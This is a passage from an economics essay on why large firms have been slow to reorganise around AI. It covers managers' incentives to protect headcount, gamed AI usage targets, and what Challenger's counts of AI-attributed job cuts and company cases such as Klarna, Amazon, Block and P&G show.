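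Most of what large firms have done with AI so far seems closer to point solutions. Text generation, the most common use in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, usually fits into an existing job, as does a coding assistant that suggests the next few lines to an engineer. But if an agent writes whole code changes, the firm may need to reconsider who reviews code, which changes need review, and how much of that review automated testing can replace.

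### The early productivity dip in manufacturing

A firm that does redesign its work may become less productive before it improves, a pattern economists call a J-curve. The best evidence is still McElheran and colleagues' study of American manufacturers. It covers industrial AI, such as cameras that spot defects and software that predicts machine failures, mostly from before language models were widely used.

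Their results give some idea of where the early losses came from. Plants that used more AI built up more half-finished goods, a sign that the stages of production were no longer well coordinated. They also bought more robots and, in the short run, employed fewer people. When McElheran and colleagues compared the same firms in 2012 and 2017, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with a productivity loss of about 2%.

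The gains came later, between 2017 and 2021. Firms that had used more AI at the start increased employment by 0.8% for each standard deviation of use, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. These figures cover only firms that survived, so they probably understate the risk of early adoption.

Plants at least 25 years old fared worse than younger ones, partly because they dropped management practices that had helped managers learn from frontline staff, such as reviewing performance figures with them and making sure they knew the production targets. Young firms have fewer such practices to lose, and those that aimed to grow by entering new markets had even smaller losses.

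In large firms, plants that hadn't adopted AI were more productive if other plants in the same company had adopted it, so the losses at an adopting plant may overstate the loss to the whole firm. McElheran and colleagues estimate this benefit at about 40%, which seems too large to apply to a typical firm.

Offices that adopt language models won't necessarily see the drop in productivity that manufacturers did. Coding became more productive at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. The manufacturing results are more relevant to an office that reorganises around AI, because it too could drop routines before its staff understand what they were for.

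### Sensible caution or organisational failure

One explanation for the lack of restructuring is that large firms are right to wait. The tools have been unreliable enough to need checking, and they are improving so fast that a firm could redesign a department around one model and find it outdated within a year. Much of the evidence fits this view. Even in the most supportive Danish workplaces, few people saved more than an hour a day by late 2024, which is a small gain to reorganise a department around. The manufacturers' early losses show that moving first can hurt a firm, especially an old one. Executives also expect to employ fewer people, so many of them don't seem to be ignoring AI.

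The other explanation is that large firms can't reorganise even when it would be profitable, because no one has the authority to change the whole process or because managers protect their own teams. The Danish difference between small and large adopters fits this explanation better. Both could buy much the same tools, so the tools' unreliability and rapid progress don't easily explain why only the smaller firms hired fewer people. But large firms may also face higher adjustment costs or have more to lose from mistakes, so waiting could be sensible for them even when it isn't for a small firm.

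Similar firms also made very different choices. Within occupations, observable firm characteristics such as size, age and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation in whether Danish employers encouraged chatbot use. If firms were carefully weighing costs and benefits, we might expect similar firms to make more similar choices, though they could differ in ways the records don't capture.

Some firms may not know where AI would help. In McElheran and colleagues' 2021 survey, 28% of plant managers said difficulty identifying uses had prevented or delayed adoption. Only cost was named more often, by 43%. About 1% named uncertainty about regulation or industry standards. An INSEAD experiment with startups suggests that firms can find more uses when they see how others have reorganised around AI.

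Almost all this evidence predates the agents of late 2026, which can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Danish pay records end in 2024, and the surveys of employment effects end in early 2026. These sources are good evidence that earlier tools didn't lead large firms to restructure, but weak evidence about what firms will do with current agents.

As agents improve, unreliability becomes a weaker excuse for keeping the old structure, particularly where work is easy to check, such as programs whose faults can mostly be caught by automated tests. The case for waiting while AI improves is as strong as before, but it doesn't justify changing nothing, because making records accessible, deciding which work needs a manager's approval and building automated tests should be useful whichever model comes next. A firm that keeps buying more capable agents but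 does none of this probably has other reasons for delay besides waiting for better AI.

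## Why managers protect their headcount

In a large firm, the middle manager in charge of a department is usually the person best placed to propose running it with fewer people. But the manager could lose pay, influence or their job as a result, even though the change may be good for the firm. If managers keep quiet for that reason, a firm can keep its old structure for years even though no senior executive decided to delay the change.

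### Managers who gain from size

In 1959 the economist William Baumol suggested that executives of large companies try to increase sales rather than profit, provided profit is high enough to satisfy shareholders. Oliver Williamson argued in 1964 that managers also like having more staff because it brings them status, security and pay. Michael Jensen added in 1986 that the problem is worst in firms with more cash than they can invest profitably, where managers can spend the surplus on growth instead of returning it to shareholders. Economists call this behaviour empire building.

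These theories are mostly about top executives. Testing whether managers lower down also gain from larger teams requires data on who reports to whom, which firms rarely disclose. *Testing Models of Hierarchy* (Smeets and Warzynski, 2006) uses such data from a large European manufacturer for 1997 to 2004. The firm's first-level managers supervised about 28 people on average. From 1997 to 2001, managers with twice that number earned 2.8% more than those with an average team, after allowing for age, education and time at the firm. For middle managers, who were responsible for about 107 workers through the managers below them, the difference was 4.1%. Both differences were about a percentage point smaller after 2001.

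Managers with larger teams were also promoted more often. Doubling the average team size was associated with an increase of about 0.07 percentage points in a manager's monthly chance of promotion, which averaged 0.24%.

A raise of 2.8% is small for supervising twice as many people. *Compensation and Span of Control in Hierarchical Organizations* (Salas-Fumás and Ortín-Ángel, 2002) similarly found that pay in Spanish firms rose by a smaller percentage than the number of subordinates. A manager who loses a quarter of a team should therefore expect to lose far less than a quarter of their pay.

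Even the small premium may reflect managers' ability rather than the size of their teams. Firms may give larger teams to people who have already shown that they manage well, and pay them more for the same reason. *Performance, Career Dynamics, and Span of Control* (Smeets, Waldman and Warzynski, 2019) develops this explanation. A good manager is worth more when more people benefit from their decisions, and a firm learns who its good managers are by watching them work. If so, the firm might think more highly of a manager who got the same work done with fewer people. But a manager considering a cut can't be sure whether senior executives will see the smaller team as a sign of skill or as a reduction in the manager's responsibilities.

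### Managers who prefer a quiet life

If managers are empire builders, they should expand their firms when shareholders have less control over management. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) tested this in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* using American takeover laws. When managers run a company badly, its share price tends to fall, and an outsider can buy it and replace them. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty states made such hostile takeovers harder. Their laws stopped a buyer from merging with the company or selling its assets for three to five years, unless the board had agreed beforehand.

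Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a Californian one, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both factories faced the same local economy, but the law protected only the Delaware company's managers. The study followed manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

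| Outcome | Change after a state passed its law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | +1.3% |
| White-collar wages | About +4% |
| Yearly chance that a firm closed or sold a plant | −2.5 percentage points, from about 9% |
| Yearly chance that a plant was newly built or bought | −1.9 percentage points, from about 6.5% |
| Total size of the firm | No significant change |
| Total factor productivity | Fell |

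These managers closed fewer plants and opened fewer, and they paid their workers more. Managers who wanted to build empires would have opened more plants, so Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the typical manager would rather avoid difficult decisions. They called this preference the "quiet life", a phrase the economist John Hicks had used about monopolists in 1935. An executive who closes a plant has to face the union, the people losing their jobs and the plant's managers. Opening one can upset the balance of power among managers. Higher wages may be a way to avoid conflict with workers.

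The one exception was employment in head offices and other support offices, which rose by roughly 9 to 12%. This evidence is weaker because the records cover only four separate years and don't give the offices' locations. But it suggests that managers' preference for a larger staff may be strongest for office workers, who do much of the work that AI can now do.

The laws protected top executives, and department heads may not behave the same way. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry also argued in 2018 that court rulings and earlier laws affected how much protection each company had, which makes comparisons like this one less reliable.

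The two theories predict different responses to AI. An empire builder should oppose job cuts but welcome AI that lets the same team take on more work. A manager who wants a quiet life has reason to avoid both, since either would mean redesigning people's jobs.

### Why executives don't simply overrule them

A chief executive can order a department to restructure. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call this right to decide "formal authority". They distinguish it from "real authority", meaning effective control over the decision, which often belongs to whoever has the information.

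In their model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed boss picks the best project for the firm, which is worth *B*. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth α*B* to the firm on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests agree. The boss accepts the recommendation because at least one of the alternatives would do serious harm and she can't tell which. If neither is informed, nothing changes. Before the cost of investigating, the firm can expect

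*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B*

Suppose the best project is worth $1 million, α is 0.6 and *e* is 0.8. A boss with a 50% chance of being informed can expect $740,000, and the subordinate's choice prevails 40% of the time. If the boss keeps the same formal powers but has so many departments that this chance, *E*, falls to 10%, the expected value falls to $532,000 and the subordinate's choice prevails 72% of the time.

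Urgent decisions have a similar effect, because they leave the boss less time to investigate. But closer supervision has a drawback too, because a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects.

The head of an insurer's claims department knows which assessments AI gets wrong and which approvals are a formality. In the model, the subordinate also chooses which projects to mention to the executive, so he can leave out a job cut and recommend a new AI tool for the existing staff instead. An executive who suspects this can still order a cut, but won't know which jobs the department can do without.

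The manager may also be right to object. AT&T's operators did several jobs that the company had to find other ways of doing before it could replace the operators, and a department head is more likely than an executive to know about such work. But it can be hard for the executive to tell an honest warning from a self-interested one.

### A cut that pays the firm and costs the manager

A manager at this insurer earns $120,000 a year and supervises 28 claims handlers, who each cost $80,000 a year. With AI, 20 handlers could do the same work. The table shows what the firm and the manager would gain or lose over three years, without discounting, if the manager proposed cutting the team to 20.

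| | Firm | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries of eight handlers | +$1,920,000 | |
| AI fees | −$420,000 | |
| Redesign and severance | −$300,000 | |
| Lower pay for running a smaller team | | −$2,900 |
| A 10% risk of losing the job, at a personal cost of $90,000 | | −$9,000 |
| The strain of dismissing eight people and redesigning the work | | −$10,000 |
| **Total** | **+$1,200,000** | **−$21,900** |

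The lower pay is based on Smeets and Warzynski's estimate, and the other figures are invented. Very little of the manager's loss comes from the link between pay and team size. Unless that link is much stronger elsewhere, managers' fear for their own jobs and reluctance to do something unpleasant probably explain their resistance better than lost salary does.

A $25,000 bonus, about 2% of the firm's gain, would change the manager's mind. But senior executives may not know the cut is possible, because only the manager has the information. If they offered $25,000 to anyone who cut eight jobs, they would also get proposals for cuts that AI couldn't support.

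### The football factories

Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, tested whether a small payment could overcome this kind of resistance at football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. Workers there used metal dies to cut hexagonal and pentagonal panels from sheets of artificial leather. The researchers invented a die that got more pentagons out of each sheet. It reduced the material cost of each pentagon by about 7% and total costs by about 1%, in an industry with an average profit margin of 8%.

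In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and expected most of them to start using it quickly. Fifteen months later, only five had made more than 1,000 balls with it. When the researchers asked the other firms why they hadn't, the most common answer was that employees resisted.

More than 90% of the firms paid purely by the piece, and the new die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning to use it. A cutter who works 10% more slowly at the same piece rate earns 10% less, while the owner keeps the saving on material. Some cutters misled owners about how useful the die was. One large firm that paid its workers a monthly salary plus a bonus bought 40 of the dies, though it hadn't received a free one.

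In September 2013, Atkin and colleagues divided the 31 original firms that were still in business into two groups. At 15 firms, they explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the die. The other 16 firms got only a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. In each group, 13 firms had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of them in the payment group had adopted it, and none in the reminder group had. The explanation and payment offer raised the chance of adoption by an estimated 27 to 32 percentage points.

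The payments came to $270 per firm, less than the $413 that the median firm could save in a month with the die, so owners could easily have afforded to pay their workers to learn it. Atkin and colleagues think that either the idea didn't occur to the owners, or changing how they paid workers seemed not worth the trouble.

The sample is small, and the firms in the payment group also got the explanation, so the payment may not account for the whole effect. The resistance came from piece-rate workers, not managers, and the die didn't threaten anyone's job. If anything, firms would need slightly more cutters because cutting was slower. The experiment is good evidence that employees can block a profitable technology by controlling what the owner knows. It is much weaker evidence that a month's pay would persuade managers to shrink their own departments, because they could lose their careers, a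 greater risk than the temporary drop in income that cutters faced.

### What happens when managers hear about job losses

Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment for *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*. In November 2025 they recruited about 2,000 people in the United States and Britain who supervised at least one employee. Each watched one of three videos, chosen at random and about two minutes long. One summarised research on how AI raises productivity, another summarised research on how it displaces workers, and a neutral one gave general facts about AI companies.

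The managers then answered questions about their plans. The table shows, in standard deviations, how each video changed their answers compared with the neutral one.

| | Video on job losses | Video on productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to adopt or expand AI | −0.43 | +0.03 |
| Willingness to argue for more AI use | −0.46 | +0.11 |
| Staffing intentions for the next year | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Willingness to argue for hiring and against layoffs | 0.00 | −0.07 |

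An effect of 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations is large for a short video. About two-thirds of the managers who saw the video on job losses were less keen on AI than the average manager in the neutral group, compared with about half if the video had had no effect.

Merritt and colleagues report that the productivity video had no significant average effect. One of the four estimates, a 0.11 increase in willingness to argue for AI, is significant at the 5% level, but one such result among four could be chance. Over 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI before watching anything, and about three-quarters said their teams used it at least weekly. The video did increase willingness to argue for AI among managers whose teams rarely used it.

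A wish to protect headcount would not by itself explain why managers turned against AI, because their staffing intentions fell too. They fell by 0.33 standard deviations in the United States, but by only 0.08 in Britain, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Managers who had been planning to hire pulled back from AI more than the rest. Merritt and colleagues suspect that the video made managers more uncertain and therefore more cautious about everything, which would be closer to the quiet life than to empire building.

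Another possible explanation is that some managers were predicting their headcount rather than saying what they wanted, because the staffing questions asked how they expected it to change. A manager who has just watched a video about AI displacing workers may reasonably expect a smaller team next year without wanting one. Managers' willingness to argue for hiring and against layoffs didn't change, which fits this explanation.

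Merritt and colleagues also asked managers what they believed about AI after watching the videos. About 40% of the fall in adoption plans was associated with a lower opinion of AI's benefits, and about 30% with greater concern about its risks. These beliefs explained little of the fall in staffing intentions. The experiment can't separate managers' worries about themselves from their worries about their staff.

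The managers in this online panel stated their intentions minutes after watching a video, and nobody checked whether they later bought less AI or hired fewer people. They ranged from first-line supervisors to senior leaders, and they probably use digital tools more than most managers do. Still, the result suggests that executives who promote AI to their managers by promising to save on staff may make those managers less willing to help.

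### Making it safe for a manager to agree

Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School start from the same problem in a February 2026 working paper, which the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Manager’s AI Dilemma* summarises. They are interested in technologies that improve a firm's results but weaken the position of the manager who has to approve them. They describe three threats to that manager:

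- **Role compression**: the manager used to make decisions and now mostly monitors a system that makes them.
- **Control shift**: decisions move elsewhere, perhaps to a central analytics team or an algorithm.
- **Span erosion**: the manager has influence over fewer people, a smaller budget or fewer processes, even if their title stays the same.

A procurement manager might therefore delay an AI tool that clearly reduces costs, because it would centralise decisions that had given the manager influence.

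Narayandas and Zhang propose changing the manager's job along with the technology. The firm would redefine the role around harder judgements, let the manager override the system, and present AI as support for the manager's analysis. It would also credibly promise the manager another role if the current one shrinks, and make a senior executive responsible for the change. They argue that these measures work only together. For example, a manager who can override the AI but has nothing else to do may still feel useless.

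Narayandas and Zhang's package is a framework, and their argument for it doesn't rest on an experiment comparing firms that used it with firms that didn't. Parts of it are plausible even so. In the insurance example, a believable promise of another job would remove the $9,000 risk, which is the part of the manager's loss that a firm can most easily reduce. But some of the measures could defeat their purpose. A manager who can override the system at will can use that power to keep the old process going, and a firm that guarantees everyone a new role gives up some of the savings.

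### Usage targets

Many firms have instead pressured people to use AI. In Merritt and colleagues' survey, 28% of American managers and 22% of British ones said their firm required it. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened when a large Chinese medical-device company imposed such a requirement.

In March 2025 the company gave its roughly 5,000 non-production staff an AI assistant that could search technical documents, customer records and regulations. It cut the time a salesperson needed to prepare for a hospital visit from 40–60 minutes to about 10, but only 14.8% of staff tried it in the first month. From April the company required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned staff the first time they fell short and fined them 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures.

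Another 31% of staff used the assistant for the first time in April, and 9% more in May. But 12% of users submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Use surged towards the end of each month. Gong and colleagues read the queries with the help of a language model and found that 31% of them were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work. Technology workers call running up AI use in this way "tokenmaxxing".

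In July the company halved the target because staff complained that meeting it took too much time. Headquarters announced the change in a memo, which some branches treated as an order and others as a suggestion. Nineteen branches switched at once, while 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. Gong and colleagues used these differences to estimate that the lower target reduced use by 29 queries a month per person, or 30%. About 90% of the lost queries were repeats or unrelated to work, and the number of useful queries did not change significantly.

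Sales per salesperson rose by 7%, which seems too much for the time saved to explain. If a pointless query takes two minutes, 29 of them take about an hour, well under 1% of a working month. The month-end rush may have come at a bad time for closing sales. Alternatively, branches that switched early may have differed in other ways, although their sales had followed similar trends beforehand. The evidence that staff gamed the target is much stronger than the evidence on sales.

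Many people tried a useful tool because of the target. But a manager could meet it without changing anyone's job, so a high usage figure gives executives almost no evidence that a department has restructured.

### Pretending to use AI, and pretending not to

Managers can also exaggerate what AI has done. For *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success*, Enriquez (2026) interviewed 50 middle managers, some of whom told executives that AI had produced work they had done themselves. One manager presented an error-free draft as the output of a tool that had failed to write a coherent version. Enriquez attributes this behaviour to a weak job market and to executives who expect enthusiasm about AI. The interviews can't show how common it is, but it can give false information to the people deciding whether to restructure.

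At two consulting firms, some employees avoided admitting that they had used AI. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Adoption Is Overloading Your Middle Managers* describes 18 interviews there with partners, managers and junior consultants. Both firms still judged people by billable hours and individual output, so admitting that AI had done the work could make them look less valuable. Junior staff said research that once took days now took half an hour. Their managers had to check the results, coach the team and learn the tools themselves, with no reduction in their other work.

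These managers had a reason to dislike AI even if it threatened nobody's job, because it gave them more work while benefiting the people above and below them. A firm might therefore reduce resistance fairly cheaply by giving managers time for the extra work and counting it in their performance reviews. Some teams at the consulting firms did something similar by temporarily lowering their targets for billable time.

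### Executives who gain from cuts

Senior executives can have the opposite incentive to middle managers. They often receive much of their pay in shares, so they may profit from a job cut even if AI can't do the work. An executive with $20 million in shares gains $400,000 if a cut raises the share price 2%. If the cut damages the business, the harm may take a year or more to appear, and the executive may have sold the shares by then. This is one reason to be careful with executives' public statements about AI and jobs. Buyout firms can go further and replace managers who resist cuts.

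An executive who has a strong reason to cut staff but knows little about which jobs AI can do is likely to use a blunt method, such as a hiring freeze or the same percentage cut for every department. Managers control that information, but the executive doesn't need it to impose a freeze. In Merritt and colleagues' survey, about 15% of American managers and 10% of British ones said their firm had an AI-related hiring freeze.

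Cutting every department by the same percentage puts managers who have already restructured at a disadvantage. Suppose two departments each had 28 people, and AI now lets 20 do the work. One manager has cut staff to 20, while the other has kept all 28. If the chief executive cuts every department by 10%, the first manager loses two people the department needs. The second loses about three and still has five to spare. Managers who expect more cuts of this kind therefore have a good reason to keep their spare staff, even if they don't care about status and don't mind difficult decisions.

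## 2023 to 2026: job cuts that firms attribute to AI

Between January and November 2026, American employers announced 142,393 job cuts for which they gave AI as a reason, about twice as many as in the previous three years combined. The count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs.

Executives can gain from attributing job cuts to AI whether or not AI does the work. News reports often quote Challenger's count as evidence that firms have started to restructure around AI, so it matters how Challenger compiles the figures and what happened at the companies that made the cuts.

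### The count since 2023

Challenger began tracking AI as a separate reason in 2023.

| Year | AI-attributed job cuts | All announced job cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,247 | 721,677 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 12,742 | 761,358 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| 2026, to November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |

*Challenger Report December 2025* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) gives the number of job cuts attributed to AI in 2025, and *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (Prokerala, 2026) gives the number for 2024. Subtracting both from Challenger's three-year total leaves 4,247 for 2023.

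Employers attributed 20,992 of the job cuts they announced in November 2026 to AI, or 28% of the month's total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), which cites the firm's November report. The figures fit the rest of the series. *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk* (Sellers, 2026) gives 121,401 AI-attributed cuts through October, and adding November's makes 142,393. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), on the firm's own website, gives the same totals for all job cuts, 75,321 in November and 692,510 for the year so far.

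AI's share of announced cuts rose faster than the number of AI-attributed cuts because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons. The 2025 total included 293,753 cuts that Challenger attributed to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's programme to shrink the federal government. Without them, AI's share that year would have been 6.0%.

The monthly figures vary widely. Employers attributed 31,039 cuts to AI in October 2025, more than half of that year's AI-attributed total, but only 142 in December. The record is 38,579 in May 2026, which was 40% of all cuts that month, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). By October 2026 the figure had fallen to 1,265. AI's abilities did not rise and fall with these figures. Challenger tracked only about 450 layoff plans in October 2025, according to TechInformed, so a few large employers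 can easily move the total.

### How Challenger decides what to count

Challenger collects layoff announcements from state labour departments and other sources, and records the reason each employer gives. It doesn't verify that AI does the work of the employees being cut. Its counts for each reason add up exactly to its total, so it counts each job cut under one reason, even if the employer named several.

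Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) shows that some job cuts are harder to attribute to AI than others. Visa announced a 7% staff reduction as part of an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger counted it under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, cut 12 nursing posts after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing nurses, but the hospital's leaders called this misleading. Challenger put those cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

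That category held 20,219 cuts in 2025 but only 12 in the first seven months of 2026. If all the 2025 cuts in it involved AI, the AI count for that year would be 75,055, and the 2026 figure would be about 90% higher instead of 160%. Some of the increase may therefore come from employers naming AI more openly. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said companies had gone from hedging about AI to "aggressively citing it". He thinks naming AI can win over investors but drive away employees.

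CME Group (2025), an exchange operator that publishes notes on economic data, points out that an announced cut can be a dismissal, an unfilled post or a withdrawn hiring plan, and that it may never happen. When a company announces cuts planned over several years, Challenger records the total at once.

The totals are also small compared with normal turnover. American employers laid off or discharged roughly 1.7 million people a month in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that rate, the AI-attributed cuts of 2026 amount to less than 1% of layoffs, even if all of them take place.

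*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, said the labour data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists also saw no wave of AI layoffs in November, though they expected AI to displace more workers after 2027. Official payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, when forecasters had expected a rise of 90,000. But one weak month is poor evidence about AI, and unemployment also fell, to 4%, according to *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (Scripps News, 2026).

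### Klarna, Amazon and Block

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, was an early and much-quoted case. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, which Klarna equated with the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna's own workforce fell from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to its share prospectus, largely because it stopped replacing people who left.

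The pressure on Klarna seems to have come more from investors than from a rival. Its valuation had fallen from about $46 billion in 2021 to under $7 billion in 2022, it was making heavy losses, and it wanted to list its shares. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. He said Klarna would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a human.

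Klarna returned only partly to human agents. Its AI assistant still handled most chats, and in late 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026, together about 9% of its corporate staff. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told employees in June 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. But he told investors that the October cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now", and blamed layers of management that had built up as the company grew. Jassy wanted Amazon to move as fast as a startup, but he didn't name a competitor that had made the cuts necessary.

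In *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026), Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas also attributed the second round more to over-hiring and removing management layers than to AI. The firm evidently didn't count those 16,000 cuts under AI, because its AI total for January was only 7,624. If Jassy had named AI as the reason, they could have tripled that total.

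Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, attributed its job cuts to AI. On 26 February 2026 it announced that it would cut its workforce from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote that the business was strong and that AI tools now let much smaller teams do more. He also predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year, so he was presenting Block as ahead of its rivals rather than responding to one.

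Block's shares closed about 17% higher the next day. The company had announced strong quarterly results and a higher profit forecast along with the job cuts, so the rise doesn't show how much investors valued the cuts.

Over-hiring also partly explains Block's cuts. The company grew from about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 to nearly 13,000 four years later, and Dorsey acknowledged that it had over-hired during the pandemic. But its gross profit had grown roughly fivefold since 2019, much faster than its staff, so over-hiring alone does not obviously explain why it cut two-fifths of its workforce in 2026.

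### Procter & Gamble and Allstate

On 19 November 2026, Luc Reynaert, head of product supply at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G), told investors that P&G would cut 20 to 30% of its product-supply jobs, including contractors, by 2030. The company had already spent several years digitising and automating its supply chain under a programme called Supply 3.0, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026).

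The plan is also a response to costs. P&G wanted up to $10 billion in productivity savings over four financial years, and it expected higher commodity costs to cut its after-tax profit by about $1.4 billion in the first year. Sellers quotes an outside strategist who asked how much of the $10 billion would be new efficiency and how much would just offset energy and freight costs. P&G's finance chief said the main aim was to reinvest the savings and grow faster than the market. That would mean taking sales from competitors, but P&G did not describe the plan as a response to a competitor's use of AI.

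P&G probably accounts for most of the AI-attributed cuts in November. The company had previously said that the affected areas had 52,000 employees in 35 countries, according to trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026). A cut of 20 to 30% would be 10,400 to 15,600 jobs, not counting contractors. P&G has its headquarters in Ohio, and Challenger can assign a cut to the state where a company is headquartered. Ohio employers announced 15,790 cuts in November 2026, compared with 1,380 a year earlier.

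If Challenger recorded 15,600 cuts for P&G and put them all under AI, all other employers together attributed only about 5,400 cuts to AI that month. This assumption is an inference from the state totals, but it fits them closely. Many of the P&G jobs would be outside the United States, and some might not disappear for another four years. November's increase would then be much weaker evidence that AI cuts had spread across the economy.

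Allstate, an Illinois-based insurer, also cited AI as a factor in job cuts. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) links Allstate's planned cuts to AI projects meant to improve efficiency. Neither that account nor Human Resources Director's mentions a competitor. American insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, slightly more than their previous record of 5,459 in November 2008, so Allstate announced at most 5,711 that month.

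The five companies mostly cited costs, efficiency and a belief that smaller teams could do more. None said it was losing customers to a firm that used AI better, so these cases provide little evidence of the kind of competitive threat that made the Minnesota mines reorganise. Amazon and Block also made their cuts while sales or profits were growing, so the theory that firms restructure when they have few orders to lose doesn't explain their timing.

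### Did AI replace the work?

An outsider can ask four questions about an AI-attributed job cut:

1. **Did output hold up?** If the firm dropped products or let its service get worse, some of the work may simply have stopped.
2. **Was AI already in use in the same function?** A firm that dismisses recruiters because its engineers have a good coding assistant has not replaced the recruiters.
3. **Did the firm avoid rehiring, offshoring or using contractors?** If it didn't, other people may be doing the work.
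4. **Can we rule out a simpler cause?** The firm may have hired too many people earlier, or it may need money for AI. In the second case AI is a cause of the cut without doing any of the work.

A firm can pass one test for the wrong reason. For example, an overstaffed firm can cut jobs and maintain its output without installing any AI. Passing the first test is therefore convincing only if the firm also passes the second and fourth.

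The table applies the tests to Klarna's customer service and Amazon's corporate cuts.

| Test | Klarna's customer service | Amazon's corporate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Output held up | The assistant handled a large volume of chats, but quality suffered | Sales grew, but they are a poor measure of what these staff did |
| AI already in the same function | Yes | Amazon did not match the lost jobs to particular AI systems |
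| No rehiring or offshoring | Klarna partly returned to human agents | Amazon said it would keep hiring in some areas |
| No simpler cause | Klarna also needed to cut costs | Management layers, over-hiring and heavy investment in AI |

Klarna's claim to have replaced some labour with AI is credible. Its assistant was already answering customers when the company counted the savings, and it kept most of that work after Klarna began hiring human agents again. The quality problem suggests that the claim that it did the work of 700 agents was too generous, because an agent who leaves customers dissatisfied has not fully done the job.

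But the fall of about 2,100 in Klarna's own workforce is much weaker evidence. Many of its customer service agents worked for outside contractors, so replacing them would not reduce Klarna's headcount. Other functions also lost staff, and Klarna had strong financial reasons to allow this.

Amazon's cuts don't count as a case of AI replacing workers, and Jassy did not present the first round as one. Executives may still have cut jobs because of AI, either because they expected it to do more of the work later or to offset what they were spending on it.

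The second explanation has limits, because Amazon's job cuts could pay for only a small part of its spending on data centres. In February 2026 Amazon expected to invest about $200 billion that year, much of it in AI. If each of the 30,000 jobs it cut cost $200,000 a year, the cuts would save $6 billion a year, or 3% of that sum. The savings could still make Amazon's accounts look a little better.

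P&G's plan is too recent for the first and third tests because most of the cuts have not happened yet. The plan will be easier to judge if P&G says which plants and tasks the automation covers. Magrini similarly advises employers to start with the business problem they need to solve, because she thinks workplace AI projects fail when firms start by asking what they can automate.

### Call centres

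Company cases can mislead because the best-known ones are unusual. Call centres allow a broader check. If AI is replacing many workers anywhere, it should show up in call centres, because the work is mostly text and speech, call centres keep detailed records of how well each contact went, and they adopted chatbots early.

Global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

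The fall from the peak may understate the change, because the industry had been growing. If employment would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, it is now about 10% below the level it would have reached. But some of that growth might have ended anyway, as customers did more for themselves in apps and the extra demand from the pandemic faded.

Offshoring can explain why call centres in rich countries lose jobs, but it can't by itself explain a fall in the worldwide total, so the global figure is more informative than a single company's layoffs. Still, it shows only that jobs fell as AI spread, not that the call centres using the most AI lost the most jobs.

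Hiring in the Philippines, one of the world's largest locations for this work, seems to contradict Revelio's figures. The country's industry association says contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, *The Straits Times* reported in November 2026. The industry has about 1.8 million workers, so it grew by roughly 3%.

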